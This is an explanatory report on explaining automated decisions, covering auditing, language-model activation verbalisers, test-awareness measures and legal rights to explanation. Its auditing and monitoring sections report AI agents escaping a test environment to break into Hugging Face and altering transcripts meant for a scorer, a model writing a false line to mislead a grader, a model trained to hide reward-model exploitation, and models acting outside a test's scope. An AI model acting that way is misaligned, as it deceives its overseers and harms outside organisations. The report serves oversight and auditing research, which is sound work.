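Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an inspector has no standard for judging one explanation more correct than another. The bank example supports this for attributions, since the model doesn't determine how much of the 30-point bonus to attribute to income. But a counterfactual is either true or false, so an inspector who can run the model can catch a false one. The inspector has much weaker grounds for objecting if the bank picks the least embarrassing of 100 true ones.

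People often trust an expert's explanations because the expert has been right before and would lose that trust by lying. Bordt and colleagues point out that this works only if the two sides keep dealing with each other and someone can check what the expert says. An applicant refused by a bank may deal with it only once, so the first condition may not hold.

### When methods disagree

An auditor might ask for several explanations of the same decision and look for what they have in common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in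 another.

Most of them did not mind if two methods gave different numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. They cared whether the methods picked out the same top features, in the same order and pointing in the same direction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, of which the simplest is:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

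Here *T_a* and *T_b* are the *k* most important features according to methods *a* and *b*. If two lists of five features have three in common, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input. One model predicted a defendant's risk category from seven facts. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts by importance tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. Agreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs, on average fewer than 10% of the top 11 words, or about one word at most, had the same position in both rankings.

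The methods sometimes agreed. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of photographs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But for individual pixels, the correlation between two of the gradient methods was 0.001.

Because explanation methods can disagree, an inspector who receives one explanation cannot assume that another respectable method would support it. Disagreement does not show that either method is mistaken, since the two may answer different questions about the model. There is also no agreed way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

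### What more access allows

An inspector can do more with access to the model itself. Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access. At the lower level, the inspector can submit any application and receive the decision and its explanation. At the higher level, the inspector can also examine the code and the training data.

| What the inspector has | What the inspector can check | What remains open |
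|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Whether they are clear and consistent with one another | Whether they have anything to do with the model |
| Answers to any query | Whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour, and how the model treats different groups | Why the company chose this model and this explainer |
| Code and training data as well | Whether the company used the explainer properly, and what happens with other settings or after retraining | Which of several reasonable explanations is the right one |

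Being able to query the model makes the biggest difference to what an auditor can establish. In the case of the bank that refuses everyone in one postcode, the inspector can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and compare the decisions. The inspector can also submit a realistic set of applications and compare approval rates. If the model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the inspector has found a gap of 20 percentage points without reading any explanation.

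Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations from the company are useless to an inspector who can query the model. The inspector's own tests may resemble LIME or counterfactual search, but the inspector designs them. They do not claim that queries can answer every legal question. For example, one common fairness test compares approval rates among people who would have repaid, and nobody knows which refused applicants would have.

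Outside investigators sometimes cannot send any queries. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

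The agents had looked for ways to alter these transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's 91-page report. A verbaliser might have provided evidence that the agents had not written themselves, but only to someone with access to the model.

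Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. If the plan is carried out in full, these evaluators could choose their own explainers and settings, which would remove much of the problem Bordt and colleagues describe.

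### Searching for a hidden motive

An explainer can help a safety team narrow its search when a language model behaves oddly and the team doesn't know what to test for. Safety teams are often in this position, whereas an inspector checking for discrimination knows to compare men and women because the law forbids treating them differently.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier. The invented Oxford study in its first set of training documents listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences in order to please the reward model, and to conceal that it was doing so.

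The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the altered model and, in some runs, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to find that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models, not just list odd behaviours. Another Claude model graded the agent's reports with a marking scheme that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports.

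Anthropic reports that agents without the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when they had a natural language autoencoder, and in fewer than 3 per cent when they did not, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found a description that linked it to known biases of reward models.

The improvement is large, but most runs still failed. An auditor can repeat the search, and if every run had the same chance *p* of success and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs would be:

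$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each run has a 12 per cent chance of finding the motive, at least one of ten runs would find it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent if the chance were 3 per cent. The real figures would probably be lower, because all the runs rely on the same autoencoder and can miss the same things. The auditor would also have to recognise one correct report among nine wrong ones.

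Other details of the experiment make it hard to predict how well the method would work on an ordinary model. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's preferences but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown motive will not know which layer is best to read.

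The autoencoder helped agents connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It did not help agents that could search the first set of training documents, because they often found the invented study almost at once. It did improve the results of agents that could search all the training data. These agents did worse than those searching only the first set, apparently because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

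### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to investigate a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user whose message mentioned vodka.

Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had inferred from very slight cues that the user was a native Russian speaker. The word "vodka" probably did not cause the switch, since the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

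The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions referred to the right language well before the reply and rarely to any other foreign language. If the verbaliser had been mentioning languages at random, the wrong ones would have appeared more often.

A model might learn to search for a user's "real" language if some of its training examples paired an English message with a reply in another language. Such pairs could arise if someone had translated the messages into English but not the replies. The researchers looked for these pairs in the training data and found them.

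These pieces of evidence differ in strength. The champagne experiment ruled out one explanation without relying on the verbaliser. The five conversations showed a consistent pattern, but the same verbaliser produced all the descriptions, so a shared bias could affect them. The training examples are the best evidence, because anyone with access can read them and they would be faulty even if every description were wrong. One could retrain the model without them to show that they caused the replies.

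### A lead is not yet proof

In the Russian case, the researchers drew a hypothesis from the descriptions, and the training data supported it. An auditor can likewise take hypotheses from an unreliable source and test them against other evidence. Testing a false hypothesis wastes some time, but a false finding in an audit report might stop the release of a sound model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

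The difference matters more because a verbaliser produces so much output. Only about a quarter of the specific details in the Opus descriptions had support in the text. An auditor who reads thousands of descriptions in search of bad intentions is likely to find an alarming sentence by chance. The auditor therefore needs to test the idea it suggests on new conversations or by a different method, and not count the original sentence as evidence.

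During testing, Claude Mythos Preview was told to write a script without macros (stored shortcuts for longer commands). It used one anyway and added a line at the top of the script saying it had not. The explainer's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

Anyone who reads the script can confirm that it contains a macro and that the line is false. But only the descriptions support the claim about the model's purpose, and the model might have added the line because the instructions mentioned macros. An auditor could repeat the task with and without signs that a grader will read the script, and see whether the false line appears more often when a grader seems likely. Anthropic recommends that researchers try to confirm findings from descriptions by independent methods before fully trusting them.

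### Signs that a model suspects a test

Auditors learn about a model mainly by watching it in artificial situations, so they need to know whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers altered its activations to weaken the signs that it recognised a test, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

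Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the verbaliser's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

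To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and described the activation at each. A language model then checked every description for references to a test. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. The researchers counted a conversation as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

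| Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| Ordinary use of Claude, from users who had agreed to share their data | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model's own text contained no mention of suspicion. The measure was above 5 per cent in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model's written text contained no sign of suspicion.

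Nobody can look up what the model really represented about its situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed something. They did this in three ways:

- Tests and ordinary use. The measure was generally higher for tests than for real conversations.
- Changes to activations. The researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing a test and those for a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
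- More realistic prompts. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The measure stayed the same or fell in every test, although some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

These results are good evidence that the measure responds to something connected with tests, but they do not fully distinguish a suspicion of being tested from the topic of testing. The measure flagged two of 50 programming conversations from inside Anthropic, and in both the user was designing a test. Similarly, a description that names SWE-bench may show only that the model recognised a familiar format.

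The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens are sampled from each conversation. If 0.6 per cent of all descriptions referred to a test and these were spread evenly, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 26 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.994⁵⁰), while sampling ten would flag only about 6 per cent for the same model. Random sampling can also miss a short passage in a long reply. In the blackmail test, the share of conversations flagged was lower than the share in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

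Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the measure only for comparisons, such as judging whether one test looks more artificial to the model than another. A figure of 26 per cent does not mean that the model thought it was in a test 26 per cent of the time, or that it put the probability of being in a test at 26 per cent.

It would be simpler to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the researchers say the model might not answer honestly, and could work out the answer from the whole conversation, including clues it had not put together when it acted.

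A dispute in 2026 shows why auditors would like a better measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being tested. Comparing the measure across models would not easily settle the question, because each model needs its own verbaliser, and one verbaliser may mention tests more readily than another.

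### When an auditor finds nothing

An explainer is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that researchers can use such tools to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little".

The auditing test makes it possible to put a rough number on this. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive. A search would find the motive 12 per cent of the time if it existed, and would never report one that did not exist. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden motive is:

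$$\frac{0.10\times 0.88}{0.10\times 0.88+0.90}\approx 0.089$$

One search that finds nothing lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance of a hidden motive only from 10 to about 9 per cent. Ten independent searches that all found nothing would lower it to 3 per cent, but real searches are not independent, and the 12 per cent detection rate applies to one planted motive in one small model. The experiment also did not measure false alarms, because every run used a model with a hidden motive.

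### Monitoring models in use

Developers also want to catch bad behaviour while people are using a model. Lindsey's December 2026 update on his team's priorities gives two reasons why developers increasingly need to read activations to do this. First, models are doing more reasoning that they don't write down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

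Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on deployed models. But his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

Even a fairly accurate monitor would raise many false alarms if serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct, so an alarm would only be a reason to look at the conversation. The auditor would also need another way to catch the ten cases that the monitor missed.

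## Can an explainer give affected people the reasons they are owed?

In 2009, Washington, D.C., tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

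The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses this case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Bax's colleagues might have wanted a causal explanation of what had lowered their ratings. They might also have wanted a normative explanation, or justification, of why those things should count against a teacher.

### Why a challenge needs the true cause

Suppose the bank with the postcode rule tells a woman that it refused her because her income is low, and that people with low incomes are more likely to miss repayments. That would be a reasonable justification for a rule about income, but the bank didn't apply one. If she believes the explanation, she may dispute the bank's view of low incomes, but she will not ask why her postcode counts against her, which the bank might find much harder to answer.

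A truthful letter would name the postcode. Naming it would not justify the refusal, but she could then ask for a justification and challenge it. If the bank replied that many borrowers in her area had defaulted, she could point to her own record of repayment, or argue that the rule shuts out an ethnic minority that lives there.

Knowing the cause of a decision may not be enough to contest it. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people who learned only that they had scored "red" would not have known that they had grounds to complain. Similarly, someone who loses a job offer because of her credit score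 may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign.

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can at best identify the cause of a decision. A language model could quickly write a justification for any refusal by a bank, but it would be a rationalisation if the bank had not chosen its rule for that reason. The justification has to come from the people who decided what the model may use.

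### Three uses, three kinds of information

Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves within institutions they cannot avoid. They need to have a say in the rules, hold decision-makers to account and plan how to meet the rules in future. A person whom a bank has already refused might use an explanation in three ways:

- To correct an error. She needs to know which of her data the model used and what values it had for them. If the bank recorded her income as 20,000 and she earns 30,000, she can send a payslip.
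- To challenge the rule. She needs to know every factor that mattered, including those she cannot change, and why the bank thinks they should matter.
- To do better next time. She needs to know which changes would lead to a different result, and whether this will still be true when she has made them.

One might object that no explanation can do all this at a reasonable cost. An explanation simple enough to understand may be too inaccurate to use, while only experts may be able to follow an accurate one. Writing a separate account for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh replies that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules, with free help from experts, and that a bank can use a complex model for its decisions and a simpler set of rules to explain them.

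A high-level description of a system can be enough for people to spot a mistake in how it treated them. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six. The system would assign them 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which they had no income and were entitled to benefits. It could then send them a notice for a debt they did not owe. They could spot this mistake from one sentence about the averaging, without seeing any code.

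However, the sentence must describe the rule that the system used. Vredenburgh accepts simplification but holds that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who rely on them. A surrogate that leaves out a minor factor could therefore be acceptable, but not one that cites income when the system used postcode. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Vredenburgh's requirements are also stricter for decisions that harm people or deny them something they are entitled to than for decisions that grant benefits.

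### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for similar uses. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what they would have to change to get a different one. They argued that none of this requires the public to understand how algorithms work. A company could also provide counterfactuals without publishing its model, which makes the proposal easier for companies to accept.

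A counterfactual can reveal an error. If a bank tells a woman who earns 30,000 that it would have approved her loan had her income been 30,000 instead of 20,000, she knows to dispute the income figure it used.

A counterfactual explanation is less useful for challenging a rule, because advice about what an applicant can change leaves out her race, and because the bank can choose which true counterfactual to report. The bank could reduce this problem by reporting several, including some that change her age, sex or race, but it has little incentive to do so.

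Advice about the future is also difficult to give, because people can rarely change one thing at a time. A woman who moves to another city for a better salary also changes her address and how long she has been with her employer. Günther and colleagues cite research on such side effects, and other work showing that a small change in a person's data can produce quite different advice. Someone can even deliberately train a model so that its counterfactuals are unstable.

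The applicant may also follow the advice without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank tells her to raise her account balance by 10,000, she could borrow the money from her sister for a week. Vredenburgh would instead explain what generally helps people repay loans and which of those things improve an applicant's chances under the bank's rules. That would encourage her to become a safer borrower, although it would tell her less about why the bank refused her this time.

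### Ten euros a month

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in its preamble. The binding text gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and it was unclear how much that covered. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

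The case began when a mobile phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, referred to as CK in the judgment. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

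Telling people that a score weights its inputs equally explains very little. Suppose a score is the average of three ratings, for age, sex and address, and a person gets 90, 80 and 10. Her score is 60, and the address rating has pulled it down. Someone with ratings of 10, 80 and 90 also gets 60, but in that case the age rating has lowered the score. Both people would receive the same statement about equal weighting, and neither could tell from it what had counted against them.

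CK also had reason to doubt what she had been told. The information she received, including her score, indicated that her credit was very good, yet the assessment used for the phone contract treated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. The Viennese court that later handled the case saw clear indications that the firm's information was false. It worried that the right would be worthless if companies could supply incorrect information and nobody could check it.

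That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data used about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

### What the Court requires

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated system worked and how it reached its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

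The word "actually" rules out a plausible account of some other procedure. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the firm had to explain the difference.

A company's explanation must at least let the affected person understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. But the company cannot use the system's complexity as a reason not to explain it.

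The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. Not every counterfactual would be sufficient. CK could not learn from one sentence about income whether the firm had also used her age or address, so a list showing the effect of changing each item would fit the judgment better.

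The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. An authority or court can therefore examine a model that the company will not show to the person assessed.

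### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the right might not apply if a bank officer treats the score as one consideration among several.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system as the basis for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope's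 *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

A bank would therefore have to explain more than its model. If an officer overruled a good score because of something in an interview, an attribution of that score would leave out the main element of the decision, so the bank would also need an explanation from the officer.

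This right, set out in Article 86, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is less clear when people can use it. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text, shows that it was not amended. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026.

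Two other provisions may leave it with little effect for now. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that its model does not yet count as one. For high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed requirements take effect, the Act applies to the organisations using them only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, this would exclude any private bank's current scoring model. A court might read these provisions differently, but an applicant in December 2026 could more safely rely on the GDPR.

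### Reasons in American credit law

American law has a narrower but more specific rule for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons. It may not simply tell her that her score was too low.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains what this means for complex models. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender cannot tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the model used something else, and it cannot leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the notice has to mention it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

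American law does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it gives her a cause for the decision without a justification. Still, the lender's notice can help her correct a mistake or improve her credit, and a lender that has to state its reasons may be less willing to discriminate.

In a footnote, the circular warned lenders that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate that the approximations are accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The Bureau also stated that lenders could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying they did not understand their own technology.

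The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the NCLC's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). This removed the Bureau's guidance on complex models but not the law it interpreted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October 2026, still lists the Act and Regulation B as requiring specific reasons. It adds that a Colorado law will require explanations of important automated decisions from January 2027. A lender still needs to validate its explainer, because naming a factor its model did not use would give the applicant a false reason.

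### Which explainers could meet these standards?

A surrogate fitted to a bank's past decisions is the riskiest choice under both the European and American rules, because its explanations can include a factor the model never used, as in the postcode example.

Feature attribution suits American notices better, because lenders have to identify the principal factors. But the choice of baseline can hide one of them. In the income and debt example, one baseline attributed the applicant's whole shortfall to income, so a notice based on it would leave out her debt. The bank should test each factor on the model itself before deciding what to list.

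Counterfactuals suit the European rule on showing how different data would change the result, as long as the bank runs them on the model that made the decision. The bank could tell our applicant that she needed both a high income and low debt. With hundreds of features, it could not report every combination, so it would also have to describe the general rule plainly and list the data used.

When a language model refuses an application, a verbaliser would be a poor source of reasons for the refusal letter. It could invent a detail, and the applicant might then try to fix a problem that does not exist. At most, the bank could use the verbaliser's description to decide what to test on the model.

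| What the person is owed | Most useful explainer | What the explainer cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the procedure and principles actually applied | Counterfactuals run on the model | A plain account of the general rule and the data used |
| AI Act: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Counterfactuals or attribution, for the model's part | What the staff did with the output |
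| US credit law: the principal factors actually used | Attribution, checked on the model | Proof that its baseline has not hidden a factor |
| A justification | None | The reasons why the rule is fair |

In its guidance, the ICO, the British data protection regulator, says that an organisation using an explainer should choose one that closely approximates the logic of its system, and should make clear to the people affected that the explainer's explanations are incomplete.

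### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues have developed a way to put those limits in writing, called an explanation card. The card gives an explainer's ordinary output together with instructions on what the reader can conclude from it. The provider has to run the extra checks, since an applicant cannot know whether the bank's model behaves sensibly.

The woman whose bank advised her to raise her balance to 14,000 dollars will probably assume that a balance above 14,000 is at least as good, and that the advice will hold if other things about her change a little while she saves. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people similar advice. All three assumptions can be false even if the counterfactual is true.

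To check whether the advice survives small changes, the bank looks for lower limits *l* and upper limits *u* on each feature, with the suggested case between them, such that:

$$f(x)\geq t\quad\text{whenever}\quad l<x<u$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's score for an applicant *x*, and *t* is the score needed for approval. Suppose the bank finds that the advice holds only for applicants under 34. The woman will be 34 by the time she has saved the money. She would have learned about the age limit from a card, but not from an ordinary counterfactual.

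Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can be uninformative about how the model behaves if its advice holds neither for cases close to the suggested one nor for people close to the applicant. If the advice holds across a region around either the suggested case or the applicant, the counterfactual is informative. That region may be too small to be useful, but the card would at least show how small it is.

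Their sample card uses the decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, an applicant should open a savings account and save 100 marks, and saving more would do no harm. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also includes the warning mentioned earlier, that the advice may fail if she opens a current account.

That warning could help her challenge the rule as well as follow it. Opening a current account seems an odd reason to lose a loan. The card doesn't include a justification, but she could ask the bank for one.

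A second sample card, for doctors, deals with SHAP. A plot of SHAP values for many patients may rise with age, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if a patient were older. In one example, raising a patient's age and keeping everything else the same lowered the prediction, because age also affected the contributions of other features. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes for similar patients when only their age changes. If those changes vary widely, the doctor knows not to use the plot to infer how the prediction would change if a patient were older.

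Günther and colleagues suggest that a company selling a scoring system could supply cards that a bank then uses to answer requests under Article 86. The bank would still have to describe what its staff did and tell applicants how long the advice will last, since a card describes the current model and could suddenly become wrong if the model is updated. Günther and colleagues leave tests with users to future work, so it is unknown whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

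### The burden on the individual

Even an accurate explanation helps only people who ask for it and act on it. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) objects that a right to explanation leaves ordinary people to challenge bad decisions themselves. Few people had used their existing right to see the data organisations held about them, and the paper expects even fewer to ask for explanations. It also warns that the remedy often comes too late for the person concerned. CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not clarify what the firm owed her until February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

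Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation* (2025), arguing that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. Vredenburgh considers the suggestion that audits could replace explanations, since they too can produce evidence of unfairness. She replies that non-experts often cannot tell from evidence alone that they have been wronged.

An inspector who compares many decisions can find discrimination more easily than one applicant can, but is unlikely to notice that the bank has overlooked one woman's freelance income. She would notice at once if the bank told her which income figure it had used.

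## Would an interpretable model, or thorough testing, serve better?

The first bank's scoring model never needed an explainer, because it fits on one line:

$$\text{score}=40h+20d+30hd$$

Here *h* is 1 if the applicant has a high income, *d* is 1 if she has low debt, and each is 0 otherwise. She can work out her own score, and an inspector can see that it doesn't depend on her postcode or sex. For decisions that seriously affect people's lives, Rudin recommends using a model of this kind instead of explaining an opaque one. Several philosophers have instead proposed keeping the opaque model and relying on testing.

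### A model made of three rules

An interpretable model, in Rudin's sense, has a restricted form that suits its field, such as a points system or a short list of rules. A program called CORELS produced this list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
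3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

To find such a list, the program makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\text{share of wrong predictions}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is hard because there are many possible lists, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

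Rudin reports that the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false alarms in that county, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of 130-entry forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of three-entry forms.

The comparison with COMPAS is good evidence that courts gain little from a secret score, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a really complex model could add. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

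People can also object to the list. A 19-year-old man, for example, can see that the model would have treated a woman with the same record differently and can ask a court whether that is fair.

### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy for people to understand it, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. She argues that limited data usually allows many different models, called the Rashomon set, to predict almost equally well. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though someone still has to look for it in each case.

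In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted defaults on the contest data as well as opaque ones did.

Readable models can also help people improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by using the results to find and correct errors in the records. Rudin and co-authors repeated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the whole process, including such corrections, is considered.

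### Where an accuracy gap remains

Newer models have made the question harder. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Its main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | AUC | Average error in the predicted default rate |
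|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.08 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 1.27 points too high |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 1.42 points too low |

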